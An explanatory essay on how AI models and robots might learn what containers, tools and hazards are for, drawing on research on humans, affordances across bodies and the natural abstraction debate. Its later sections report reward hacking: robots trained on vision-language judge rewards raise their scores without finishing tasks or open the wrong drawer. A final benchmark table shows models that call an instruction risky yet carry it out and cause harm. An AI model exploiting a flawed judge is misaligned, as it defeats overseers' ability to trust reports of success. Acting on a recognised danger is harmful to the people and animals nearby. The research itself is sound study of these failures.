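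People born with one hand made more mistakes about pictures of the hand they had than about pictures of the one they lacked. This makes sense as a bias in guessing. If they couldn't easily imagine their own hand in the position shown, they tended to answer that it was the other one. Once Maimon-Mor and colleagues separated this bias from the ability to tell left from right, the three groups were about equally able. People born with one hand were also slower on awkward positions than people who had lost one, although not significantly slower than people with two.

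Many people who have lost a hand still feel that they can move it. Among 15 such participants, those who could move their phantom fingers faster also judged photographs of hands faster, with a correlation of about 0.7. Their age when they lost the hand, and so how long they had used it, made no clear difference. A phantom hand can't be seen, so the result suggests that people use their sense of movement to judge pictures of hands. A correlation can't prove this, and the sample was small.

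A person can know what hands or tools are for without knowing which hand is in a photograph. Having the body seems to help in cases like this task and the moving dots, which depend heavily on the shape and movement of a body and take more than a quick look.

### What blind people know about colour and tools

People born blind lack a sense rather than the ability to act, but they show how much a person can learn about something from other people's words. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, describe a study in which blind and sighted people rated how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The verbs included "sparkle", "glimmer" and "stare". The two groups gave extremely similar ratings.

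Ostarek and Bottini point out that these words may not be purely visual. A blaze is more intense than a twinkle, and a glow is steadier than a flicker, but people can also hear or feel differences in intensity and steadiness. Colour is a harder test because people can experience it directly only through sight. In another study Ostarek and Bottini describe, people born blind did not seem to know what colour many animals are. They have to rely on what sighted people say, and sighted people rarely mention that an elephant is grey.

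But blind people know much more about why things have colours. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. Yet both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars. A stop sign's colour is part of how it works, while a car's is mostly a matter of taste. The groups also gave similar explanations for colours, including those of objects the researchers had invented.

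Language had therefore conveyed the purpose of a colour better than the colour itself. This matters for concepts based on function, which depend on what things do and why. People explain why soup needs a lid more readily than they mention that the lid is blue. If language conveys explanations better than isolated facts, a learner with only text may find it easier to learn what a container is for than what a particular container looks like.

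Brain responses to tools don't depend on sight. In *Tool Selectivity in Left Occipitotemporal Cortex Develops without Vision*, Peelen, Bracci and colleagues played the names of tools, animals and large objects to blind and sighted people. The two groups had nearly identical responses to tools in a part of the visual cortex. *The Representation of Tools in Left Parietal Cortex* reports the same result for a brain area involved in using tools.

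Blind people handle tools, and people born without hands see them, so the findings on the two groups together do not show that the brain can learn about tools with neither sight nor touch.

### Knowing what a tool is for and knowing how to use it

People with apraxia, a disorder often caused by a stroke, have trouble carrying out actions even though their basic movement and sensation still work. Some can say what a tool is for but not how to handle it. Buxbaum, Veramonti and Schwartz (2000) describe two such patients, who still knew which objects served the same purpose but had trouble judging which ones people handle in the same way, such as piano and typewriter keys.

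The reverse also happens. Sirigu, Duhamel and Poncet (1991) studied a man who could still explain that a safety pin opens, goes through something and closes again, but could no longer say what anybody would use it for.

A third kind of knowledge can survive when people forget how to use familiar objects. Hodges, Spatt and Patterson (1999) tested people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge. The patients had forgotten how to use many ordinary objects, but they could still choose the right tool for a mechanical puzzle from several unfamiliar ones and use it. Many patients with damage to the left side of the brain have trouble with both familiar and unfamiliar tools. Some researchers argue that these patients have lost the ability to reason about physical properties such as stiffness and shape.

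People can also remain able to recognise others' actions when their own ability to act declines. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite the case of J.R., whose ability to perform actions declined over three years as a disease damaged the areas of the brain that control movement. J.R. still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. Some patients with similar damage lose this ability, but their damage usually extends beyond the areas that control movement.

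So somebody can know what a tool is for, how to hold it, or how it works mechanically without knowing the other two. A model's answer that a knife is for cutting shows only knowledge of what the knife is for, and judging whether a strong knife would open a tin requires mechanical knowledge. Like the patients with Parkinson's disease, these people had years of normal experience before they became ill, so their cases don't show how anybody acquires such knowledge.

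### Feet, words and ancestors

People born without hands still act, using their feet to open doors, play instruments and operate smartphones, and some become very skilled. Vannuscorps and colleagues tried to allow for this by filming hand movements that feet can't make, such as gripping the lid of a bin between fingertips and thumb, so participants can't have recognised the movements from making them themselves. But the participants had opened bins, and people learn the same thing about bins whether they open them with a foot or a hand.

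This limits what the studies can show about function-based concepts. They are good evidence that people don't have to make a particular movement to understand it, but they don't show whether somebody could learn what bins are for without ever having opened one.

Ostarek and Bottini also argue that people who can't mentally replay the feeling of moving a hand may replay what they have seen instead. The evidence then counts against the claim that understanding hand actions always requires simulating one's own hand movements, but not against the broader claim that it requires replaying some kind of experience. Sight and sound can supply that experience without action, so this objection helps grounded-cognition theory in general more than it helps the view that learners must act.

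All the adults in these studies had also learned from language, which makes it harder to work out what they had learned by watching. This matters less for AI, because text is passive data too. But people don't learn language passively, because they can ask questions, which a model in its first stage of training can't do. For example, a child who hears that the hob is hot can ask whether the kettle is hot too, and somebody will usually answer.

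A more difficult problem is that some of this knowledge may be inherited. Gibson and Walk found that chicks less than a day old, and young goats as soon as they could stand, avoided the deep side of the visual cliff, though they had never fallen off anything. The animals presumably inherited this tendency from ancestors that survived because they kept away from edges. If people inherit similar knowledge, their understanding of actions they have never performed may still depend on what earlier generations did, and a newly created neural network has no such ancestors.

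*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on the cerebellum, quotes a suggestion by Striem-Amit and colleagues that the overlap between hands and tools emerged because it was advantageous to process both as parts of one system.

There are reasons to doubt that people inherit anything very specific. One part of the visual cortex specialises in letters, but only in people who have learned to read. Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved an area for it, so experience alone can evidently produce that kind of specialisation. If people inherited a complete internal model of a hand, we might also expect those born without a hand to feel a phantom one. Reilly and Sirigu (2011), in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, note that the vast majority do not.

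Evolution can't have taught anybody about tin openers, bleach or ceramic hobs. People may inherit something more general, such as a tendency to expect solid objects not to pass through one another, an interest in what hands do, and a fear of heights. Babies could then learn about containers from a few examples because they already divide the world into solid objects and know where to look. A model has to get these things from its design or its training data. It has far more data than any baby, so lacking this inheritance may slow its learning without preventing it, but we can't work out from studies of people how much data would be enough.

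### A learner that has never acted at all

Every person and animal in these studies had acted in some way. Vannuscorps and Caramazza recruited a man born without arms or legs, but left out his results because he had to do the tests on a smartphone while lying face down beside it, which made the films much smaller. Even he could turn his head and choose where to look. The kittens that were carried in Held and Hein's experiment could move their heads and paws inside the box, and Walk's kittens could follow the toy cars with their eyes. Babies suck, kick and cry from birth, and learn that crying brings somebody.

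A learner may need to have acted in some way before it can make sense of what it sees others do. By turning its head many times, a baby may learn which changes in a scene it caused and which happened by themselves, and use that distinction from then on. Someone born without hands would learn this distinction as well as anyone else. Studies of people who lack one kind of action can't rule out this possibility, because those people can always act in other ways.

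These findings make it hard to maintain that each concept needs its own practice. A person can recognise scissors in a mime without having used them in that way, a blind person can explain why stop signs are all the same colour, and a baby can learn about covers from a few demonstrations. If some experience of acting is necessary, it may be quite general, and it need not involve the same objects. That would favour the roboticists' intermediate view that a little action can teach a lot after much watching.

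A model trained only to predict text or images is the closest thing to a learner that has never acted. GPT-3 had no limbs, no ancestors and no eyes to direct, yet its predictions distinguished, if only weakly, between drying one's feet with a shirt and with a pair of glasses. Such results are more direct evidence about learning without action than psychologists can get from people. They are becoming harder to collect because most leading models now go on to learn by trial and error. A developer could get clearer evidence by testing a model at the end of its first stage of training, before it has acted in any environment, and again after it has learned by trial and error.

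## Whether different agents would arrive at the same functional concepts

A model that learns what things are for by acting may learn how they matter to it rather than to people. A robot with a steel gripper can repeatedly lift a roasting tin out of a hot oven, and its body will give it no sign that hot tins are hazards. A model that has only watched cooks will have seen them reach for a cloth, which is evidence of the hazard. Since affordances depend on the agent, interaction could move a model's concepts away from human ones even as it makes the model more capable. How far they would move depends on how much of a concept comes from the agent's body and purposes and how much from the world all agents share.

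### Stairs for long legs, short legs and wheels

In 1984, the psychologist William Warren measured how the limit of one affordance, whether a step can be climbed, depends on the body. Short and tall people looked at steps of different heights and judged whether they could climb them. As *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes, Warren took the limit to be the height that people called climbable half the time. The limit was higher for tall people, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided each group's limit by leg length. Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) give this ratio as 0.88 for both groups.

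Warren also derived the limit from the way a leg bends:

R = L + L₁ − L₂

Here R is the highest climbable step, L is the length of the leg, L₁ is its length above the knee and L₂ is its length below. For a 93 cm leg with 41 cm above the knee and 52 cm below, R is 93 + 41 − 52 = 82 cm, or 0.88 of the leg's length. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height, according to *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center.

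| Agent | Leg length | Highest climbable step |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 190 cm standing and 97 cm sitting | 93 cm | 82 cm |
| Child, 102 cm standing and 57 cm sitting | 45 cm | 40 cm |
| Robot on plain wheels 10 cm across | None | About 5 cm, the radius of the wheels |

The adult and the child can both climb an ordinary 18 cm stair, but the robot can't. Only the adult can climb a 60 cm ledge. The child's figure assumes that the ratio Warren found in adults also holds for small children. Later researchers had to add terms for older people, whose legs are weaker and less flexible.

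The adult and the child classify the ledge differently, but the same rule predicts both of their limits from leg length. A learner that knew this rule could work out the limit for anyone whose legs it could measure. The rule doesn't apply to the robot, which has no legs, so a learner would need a more general understanding of bodies and steps to predict the limits of all three. A robot that learned only from its own attempts would find out that anything above 5 cm is a barrier to it, but would have no evidence about what people can climb.

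We should expect different agents to agree more about containers than about tools or hazards, because whether an object works as a container depends less on who uses it. A colander leaks whether an adult, a child or a robot fills it. Whether an object works as a tool depends on what the agent can grip, and whether it is a hazard depends on what can hurt the agent.

### One object, several grippers

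Some roboticists assume that affordances are the same for every body. *From Passive Video to Editable Experience* (2026), which describes a system for turning videos of people into robot demonstrations, assumes this of both graspability and pourability. The assumption is more plausible for pourability. A jug's spout works whether a person or a robot tips the jug, but a jar that fits easily in a hand may be too wide for a gripper.

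Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, started from marks that people had made on objects to show where to grasp them. In simulation, a robot arm tried five approaches to each marked point, with each object in 200 positions. The researchers kept a mark only if at least one attempt lifted the object. They then trained a network to predict the surviving marks from the object's shape and 21 numbers describing the robot: four for its reach, five for its gripper and 12 for the limits of its joints. These numbers change how the network uses each feature of the shape:

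h̃ = γ(e)h + β(e)

Here h is the feature, e is the list of 21 numbers, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network computes from that list. The network did better than a version that received no information about the robot. Both robots in the test had the same arm and differed only in their grippers, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a robot with a very different body.

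The design shows how agents could share most of what they know about objects and still disagree about where to grasp them. The network describes an object's shape the same way for every robot, but where to grasp it depends on the robot's body.

### What VLMs assume about bodies

Vision-language models (VLMs) learn mostly from pictures and text about people, so they might describe what a person could do with an object even when asked about a robot. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The test used real and computer-generated footage of 100 kinds of object, including books, pebbles and metal rods. For each picture, the models had to list the actions a particular robot could perform and the objects it could perform them on.

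Six of the robots were cylinders half a metre tall, each with one ability: scooping, pushing, lifting, cutting, picking or collecting. A seventh had two arms, two legs and "the same capabilities as a human". The models received a short description of the robot each time. The researchers scored the answers by

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct answers, FP counts wrong answers and FN counts correct answers that the model left out. A perfect score is 1.

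For the humanoid robot, Claude averaged 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. The models often suggested common human actions, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a soft toy, and left out pushing, one of the three actions on the answer key. Jones and colleagues interpret this as a bias from human-centred training data. But this robot had human abilities, so it could have thrown the ball.

The cylinders are a better test of that bias, and the models suggested far fewer human actions for them. Gemini had the best average, at 0.50. A few sentences about the body were apparently enough to stop the models assuming a human one, although those sentences contained much of the answer. For example, the description of the pushing robot included its ability to push large, heavy objects.

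Most of the remaining errors were omissions, but some answers did not fit the robots' physical limits. The lifting robot could lift only what it could get underneath, yet Claude and GPT-5 listed things lying on the ground. Only one of the 100 objects counted as liftable for this robot, so the test of lifting was narrow. The cutting robot could cut paper, plastic and wood, and the models listed a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot as things it could cut. The researchers suspect that the models don't understand materials well. However, many screwdrivers have plastic handles and many paint pots are plastic, so the question may have been unclear.

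The models also did better with food, litter and sports equipment than with construction items, perhaps because their training data show people handling these more often. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle these limits better. The results suggest that a model trained on human data assumes a human body by default and can partly adjust when given a description of a different body. That default will often be right for an assistant that works for people.

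### Why different minds might share concepts

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, expects many kinds of mind in our world to settle on roughly the same concepts. This is part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he explains in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. Under the hypothesis, people mostly use these concepts too, and the concepts capture information that stays relevant far from its source.

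To see what "far from its source" means, imagine a series of shells around a bottle of water, one inside another. Anything that happens in the bottle can affect the outside world only by passing through each shell in turn. Noise destroys some information on the way, so the outer shells never reveal more about the bottle than the inner ones:

I(X; S₁) ≥ I(X; S₂) ≥ I(X; S₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

Here X is the state of the bottle, S₁ is the innermost shell, and I measures how much a shell reveals about the bottle. This information never increases from one shell to the next and can't go below zero, so it must level off. After that, each shell passes on nearly all the information that is left. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, only information that survives almost perfectly from one step to the next can matter at a great distance.

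Wentworth points out that although a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid. The bottle's position still affects distant things after the effects of each molecule's exact motion have become undetectable. Any agent that wants to affect distant things, whatever it is made of, has reason to track those few numbers.

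Wentworth's other main argument is based on how quickly babies learn words. If an image consists of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide them into apples and everything else. A learner that treated every division as equally likely would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one, but a baby needs only one or two. The baby must therefore begin with a short list of things that a word could plausibly mean, and the adults around it must have a similar list. Natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. But babies and adults also have similar brains and bodies, which could explain the match without implying anything about machines.

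The hypothesis fits containers well. A leaking bottle wets the bag, the papers in it and perhaps the desk of whoever receives the papers, so many kinds of agent have reason to care whether bottles leak. The hypothesis fits stairs less well because, although information about a step's height can travel a long way, whether the step is climbable depends on the climber's legs.

Wentworth says the mathematics doesn't yet cover which agents will converge, and it allows different concepts to be natural in different places. In an example from the interview, a house beams a television programme in one direction, so only things in the beam receive information about it. Similarly, a robot without skin receives little of the information that teaches people to avoid hot tins.

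Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a generally capable agent isn't limited to the senses it starts with. It often can't know in advance which facts it will need, so it has reason to learn widely and to build instruments for what it can't sense. A robot without skin, for example, can detect heat with a thermal camera. The robot could therefore acquire something like the human concept of a hot tin, but its training may not give it a reason to.

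### Yudkowsky's prediction about affordances

In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggested that the hypothesis accounts for most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. He thought Yudkowsky believed that AI systems would have fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky was right at about 10–20%.

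Yudkowsky replied under the post with a more moderate view. He expects some overlap in concepts used only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI. But he expects "increasing disalignment" as the concepts turn to "affordances and actions", and the largest differences in concepts that depend on a mind's own workings. For example, an AI that never experiences effort may have no concept matching the human idea that something is easy to understand.

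The reply doesn't explain why affordances should differ, but Warren's stair study suggests a reason. If a concept's boundary depends on the agent's body, agents with different bodies will draw it in different places. Differences in purpose have a similar effect, since a robot that never eats has no use of its own for a soup bowl.

Another commenter, Martin Randall, applied the argument to people. A deaf person and a hearing person both have thoughts about electrons, he wrote, but their concepts of affordances and actions will match less closely. The studies of people who lack a sense or a limb suggest that such differences can be small. People born without typical arms recognised mimed tool use about as easily as anybody else, and blind people explained the colours of objects much as sighted people did. A deaf person who has never heard a doorbell can still know what it is for. But all these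 people share a language and a society with everyone else, and would probably know less about other people's affordances if they didn't. An AI trained on human data has some of the same help, but one that learned only from its own actions would have none.

Wentworth answered in detail a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does. But he thought even a very different mind might need it to predict people, although he wasn't confident of this. He spent more of his answer on corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Yudkowsky had counted this among the concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, and Wentworth had come to doubt that. He didn't discuss affordances separately, but his point about predicting people also applies to them. A wheeled robot that can't climb stairs still needs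 to know that people can if it has to predict where they will go.

### Knowing what a thing does for people and acting on it

An agent can know how a person could use an object, or be harmed by it, without using that knowledge to choose its own actions. A vet who knows that chocolate is more poisonous to dogs than to people eats it herself but keeps it away from her patients because she cares what happens to them. Someone who disliked dogs could know the same thing and leave the chocolate on the floor.

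What an object makes possible, including the harm it can do, depends on the body that encounters it. Recordings of people mostly contain examples of what objects can do for or to people, while a robot's own trials produce examples of what they can do for or to the robot. A robot carrying a hot tin needs information about what its gripper can hold. When it decides where to put the tin down, it also needs information about what the tin would do to a person, and it has to give that information weight in its decision.

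Passive human data may therefore be better than a robot's own practice for learning what things do for people, because the data are about people. They also show what people want done. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a robot on recordings of a robot putting eggs into cartons. People then recorded themselves sorting eggs by colour into two cartons, a task that was not in the robot recordings. Without the human recordings, the robot placed eggs more or less at random and put 57% in the correct carton. With them, it put 78% in the correct carton. The robot could have practised alone indefinitely without learning that people wanted the colours separated.

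But a robot can also learn through interaction what matters to people. If a simulator included people and the training penalised burns to them, a robot could learn by trial that hot tins are hazards. What a learner picks up by acting depends on whose outcomes the training measures. The robot trials described earlier mostly recorded whether an object had moved or reached its target, not whether somebody could then use it safely.

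A robot and a person also don't need identical concepts to work together. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, shows mathematically that they need to resolve a difference only if it can change the result of the task. Let Ω be the set of situations that the agents can't tell apart by comparing what they know, and let Θ be the set in which the same response is appropriate. What they know is sufficient if

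Ω ⊆ Θ

Suppose two agents are waiting for an object to reach a hand-off point. One estimates that the object is 6 m away and moving at 2 m/s, so it will arrive in three seconds. The other estimates the time directly and also gets three seconds. Comparing their answers can't reveal an error they share, such as both being a second late. Such an error is harmless if they only need to move at the same moment, but if they have to catch the object, both will miss it. To find the error, they need another measurement, such as when the object passes a landmark.

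By the same reasoning, a person and a robot can store soup together even if the bowl is heavy for one and light for the other. They can't do it reliably if they disagree about whether the bowl leaks. They also can't do it if they both wrongly believe a cracked bowl doesn't leak, so matching concepts don't guarantee success.

### Comparing agents with different bodies

Researchers could test this directly by training several agents from scratch in the same simulated kitchen, with no human data. If the agents started from the same pretrained model, they would share concepts for that reason alone. One agent might have two hands, another a suction cup and a third a scoop on wheels. Researchers could then compare the agents' representations of physical events, such as falling and leaking, and of containers, tools and hazards. Yudkowsky's view predicts that the agents will agree much more closely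 about the events than about what things are for. Wentworth's predicts that a fairly simple translation between the agents' representations will work for both.

Some researchers have tested parts of this question, starting from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that different world models of the same environment converged to some extent, within limits set by their architecture. For several pairs of models, a simple mapping between their representations preserved planning performance. *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) found that a model trained to understand actions and another trained to carry them out also developed more similar representations, particularly of successful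 attempts.

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" on a small grid. It learned the meanings of the words only from the actions that went with them. The researchers then compared its representations of the instructions with those of language models and vision-language models. The alignment scores were between 0.70 and 0.73 for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, which generate text, and for BLIP, which learned from captioned images. These scores are nearly as high as those between language models. Alignment with CLIP and with BERT, an older language model, was significantly weaker.

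The test's 108 instructions, however, combined only six phrases, three objects and six colours, so two models could match closely just by grouping instructions that shared an action, object or colour. One of the objects was a box, but no task involved putting anything in it. The agent learned by copying a program's demonstrations and had only one kind of body. The study therefore shows that learning to act can produce language-like groupings, but not that agents with different bodies would form the same ones.

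Kareer and colleagues compared human and robot bodies, but within one model. Without earlier robot training, the model represented human and robot recordings separately. As the researchers increased the variety of scenes, tasks and robots in that training, the two sets of representations came to overlap, and the human recordings became more useful. The human recordings gave no benefit with little or no earlier training, but with the full mixture they raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%.

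This fits Wentworth's view, since variety seems to lead a model to concepts that work for more than one body. But the same model learned from both kinds of recording, and the researchers had put the hand movements into roughly the same format as the robot's. They also judged the overlap from a t-SNE plot, which can distort distances when it flattens many dimensions into two. Agents that had never shared data might not converge.

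Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, measured how well a model's view of a scene matches the movement that a robot makes there. For each of N recordings, they found the k others that looked most alike to the model, Vᵢ, and the k with the most similar arm movements, Mᵢ. The basic score is the average overlap:

(1/Nk) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Mᵢ|

Across 12 robot models, a refined version of this score correlated with success at simulated tasks (0.717). The scores of eight VLMs, measured before any robot training, also correlated with the success of the robot models later built from them (0.681). Passive training had therefore already given some of these VLMs a more useful arrangement of scenes than others.

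The robot's body mattered in only one of two comparisons. For the 12 robot models, recordings from two different one-armed robots gave similar correlations. For three models that control two-armed robots, the correlation was 0.999 with recordings of two arms but 0.246 with recordings of one. Three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference, because a change in one could greatly alter the correlation.

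Even with more models, the score would be an imperfect test of functional concepts. A model could lose points for distinguishing bowls from sieves because a robot lifts both in much the same way.

A better test would also need bodies that differ in more than their grippers. In *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) propose training on a much wider range of bodies and call for evaluations that better describe the differences between them. Researchers could then check whether agents still agree about containers when their bodies differ enough to change which objects count as tools or hazards.

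## What follows for goals stated in terms of containers, tools and hazards

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the leftover soup in a sealed container. The system controlling the robot has to understand the instruction, which includes knowing that a colander won't do and that a bowl with a plate on top isn't sealed. It also has to recognise whether it has succeeded, by telling a lid that has clicked into place from one that only rests on the rim. And it has to keep to what the instruction means while it searches for a quick or easy way to do the job, so it shouldn't settle for cling film stretched over a pan, even though that may look like a seal in a photograph.

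A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. Current models understand ordinary instructions of this kind well, although their scores on affordance tests depend heavily on how the question is asked. Recognising when a goal has been met is harder. Keeping to the goal's meaning while searching for a plan is harder still, because a mistake that barely affects a model's average score can determine which plan it carries out.

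### How a learned judge scores a robot's work

It is hard to write a program that detects a sealed container from camera images. Developers therefore often use a learned judge: a VLM receives the instruction and a recording of the robot's attempt, then answers whether the attempt succeeded. A robot can use the answer as a check and try again after a "no". Developers can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training then adjusts the robot's policy, the program that turns camera images into movements, to increase

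V = E[Σₜ γᵗ r̂ₜ]

Here r̂ₜ is the judge's score at step t, γ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less, and E is the average over many attempts. The formula doesn't include true success, so training raises the judge's score and improves success only to the extent that the judge is right.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models as judges on 2,831 recordings of robots. Each model scored attempts from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task finished). GPT-5's scores were off by 0.81 points on average. The best judge, an eight-billion-parameter model the researchers trained for this task, was off by 0.67.

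Most robot recordings show somebody doing the task properly, so they had to create failures to train it. They paired videos of successes with instructions for a different task, or cut the videos short. A smaller judge trained without these artificial failures had an average error of 1.45 points, compared with 0.85 for one trained with them.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from a person or from one of two judges. The table shows success over 20 trials.

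| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| The researchers' judge | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot, the starting policy and the learning method were the same each time, so most of the difference probably comes from the quality of the rewards. When the rewards came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind built for reasoning about physical tasks, the robot learned almost nothing about moving the monkey.

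### How often judges are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLMs as judges of 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depended on whether parts had fitted together, no model scored above 0.60. Similarly, a lid that has clicked shut differs from one that hasn't by a few millimetres, which take up very little of the picture.

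The judges also tended to mark attempts as successful when the evidence was unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of one model's reasoning and found that it often noted what was uncertain but still concluded that the attempt had succeeded. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

Newer models do better, at least in some settings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge and compared it with current general models, first on one type of low-cost robot arm and then on eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera.

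| Judge | Balanced accuracy on the low-cost arm | Balanced accuracy in the eight other settings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev received at least ten images of each attempt and the general models only four, so the table isn't a fair comparison between them. But every judge did far worse in the other settings than on the low-cost arm, and a developer who had tested only on that arm would have expected about a third as many errors as the judges made elsewhere.

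Some of the missing information wasn't in the recordings. Chen asked a person to label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and for 65 of them the person couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. A few still images can also miss a brief spill. When RoboJev saw only the last image from each camera, it was noticeably worse at telling successes from failures in unfamiliar settings. This matters for instructions about tools, because a photograph of an open tin doesn't show whether the robot used the tin opener or the best carving knife.

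### A planner that picks the cheapest plan

Consider an invented example with a judge slightly better than any in the table. A planner comes up with 1,000 ways to store the soup, and 100 of them would really leave it in a sealed container. The judge accepts 95% of the good plans and only 2% of the bad ones:

good plans accepted: 100 × 0.95 = 95

bad plans accepted: 900 × 0.02 = 18

share of accepted plans that fail: 18 / (95 + 18) ≈ 16%

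The failure rate is much higher than 2% because the planner produces nine bad plans for every good one. If it chose at random from the accepted plans, it would fail about one time in six.

But planners usually prefer plans that take less time or effort, and bad plans often do. Laying a lid on a box is quicker than pressing down all four corners. If even one of the 18 bad plans that the judge accepted is quicker or easier than all 95 good ones, a planner that minimises time or effort will choose it and the soup will leak, even though the judge correctly rejected 882 of the 900 bad plans.

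A wider search makes this more likely. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all 900 bad plans is 0.98⁹⁰⁰, or about one in 80 million. To have a 95% chance of rejecting them all, it could accept no more than about one bad plan in 17,500. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robots' behaviour, makes the same distinction between uses. Good average accuracy may be enough for a judge that sorts existing recordings, but a judge that supplies rewards, or decides whether a robot may act, needs to have "no exploitable region", because the search will tend to find any that exists.

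Researchers have seen this happen in training. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a VLM as the judge while a simulated robot learned to fit a nut onto a peg. The robot's reward kept rising, but it never completed the task. In a can-moving task, the same kind of judge passed 26.1% of clips in which the robot hadn't finished.

That failure is easy to notice if somebody checks the true success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is easier to miss. A simulated robot was trained to open the middle drawer of three, with rewards from a judge called Robometer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success instead, success rose by 13.9 points, and the change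 in wrong-drawer failures was too small to distinguish from chance.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving too far from where it started. The best policy under such a penalty makes each possible attempt τ more or less likely according to its reward:

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Here r is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. Most failures scored very low because the robot had hardly moved anything, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer attempts. This only required the judge to score opening the wrong drawer above doing nothing, not above opening the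 right one.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials. In a simulated stacking task, the rate at which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. A robot learning to store soup could fail in the same way if the judge gives a near-maximum score for sealing a different box.

### Noticing hazards while doing something else

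Someone who says "Leave nothing dangerous on the floor" is telling the robot to look for hazards. More often, people give an instruction that doesn't mention danger and expect the robot to notice any hazards itself.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models can judge such situations. Each question describes a context and gives an instruction, sometimes with a picture. The model answers whether carrying out the instruction would be desirable, and the researchers compare its answers with people's. They also test whether giving the robot a "constitution", a set of written rules, brings the model's answers closer to people's.

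Some of ASIMOV's questions come from hospital injury reports. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs can spot unsafe robot actions in videos, uses injury records from about 100 American hospitals. These records are passive data about accidents that ordinary footage rarely shows, such as burns from a hot hob, because people are careful to avoid them.

In both benchmarks the model comments on a scene without controlling the robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that recognise a danger also avoid it. It used 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which following the instruction always causes harm, so the only safe response is to refuse. For example, the instruction might be to close a microwave when a cat is in the path of the door. Twelve VLMs controlled a robot arm in these scenes and, separately, answered whether each instruction was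 risky.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger when acting | Caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
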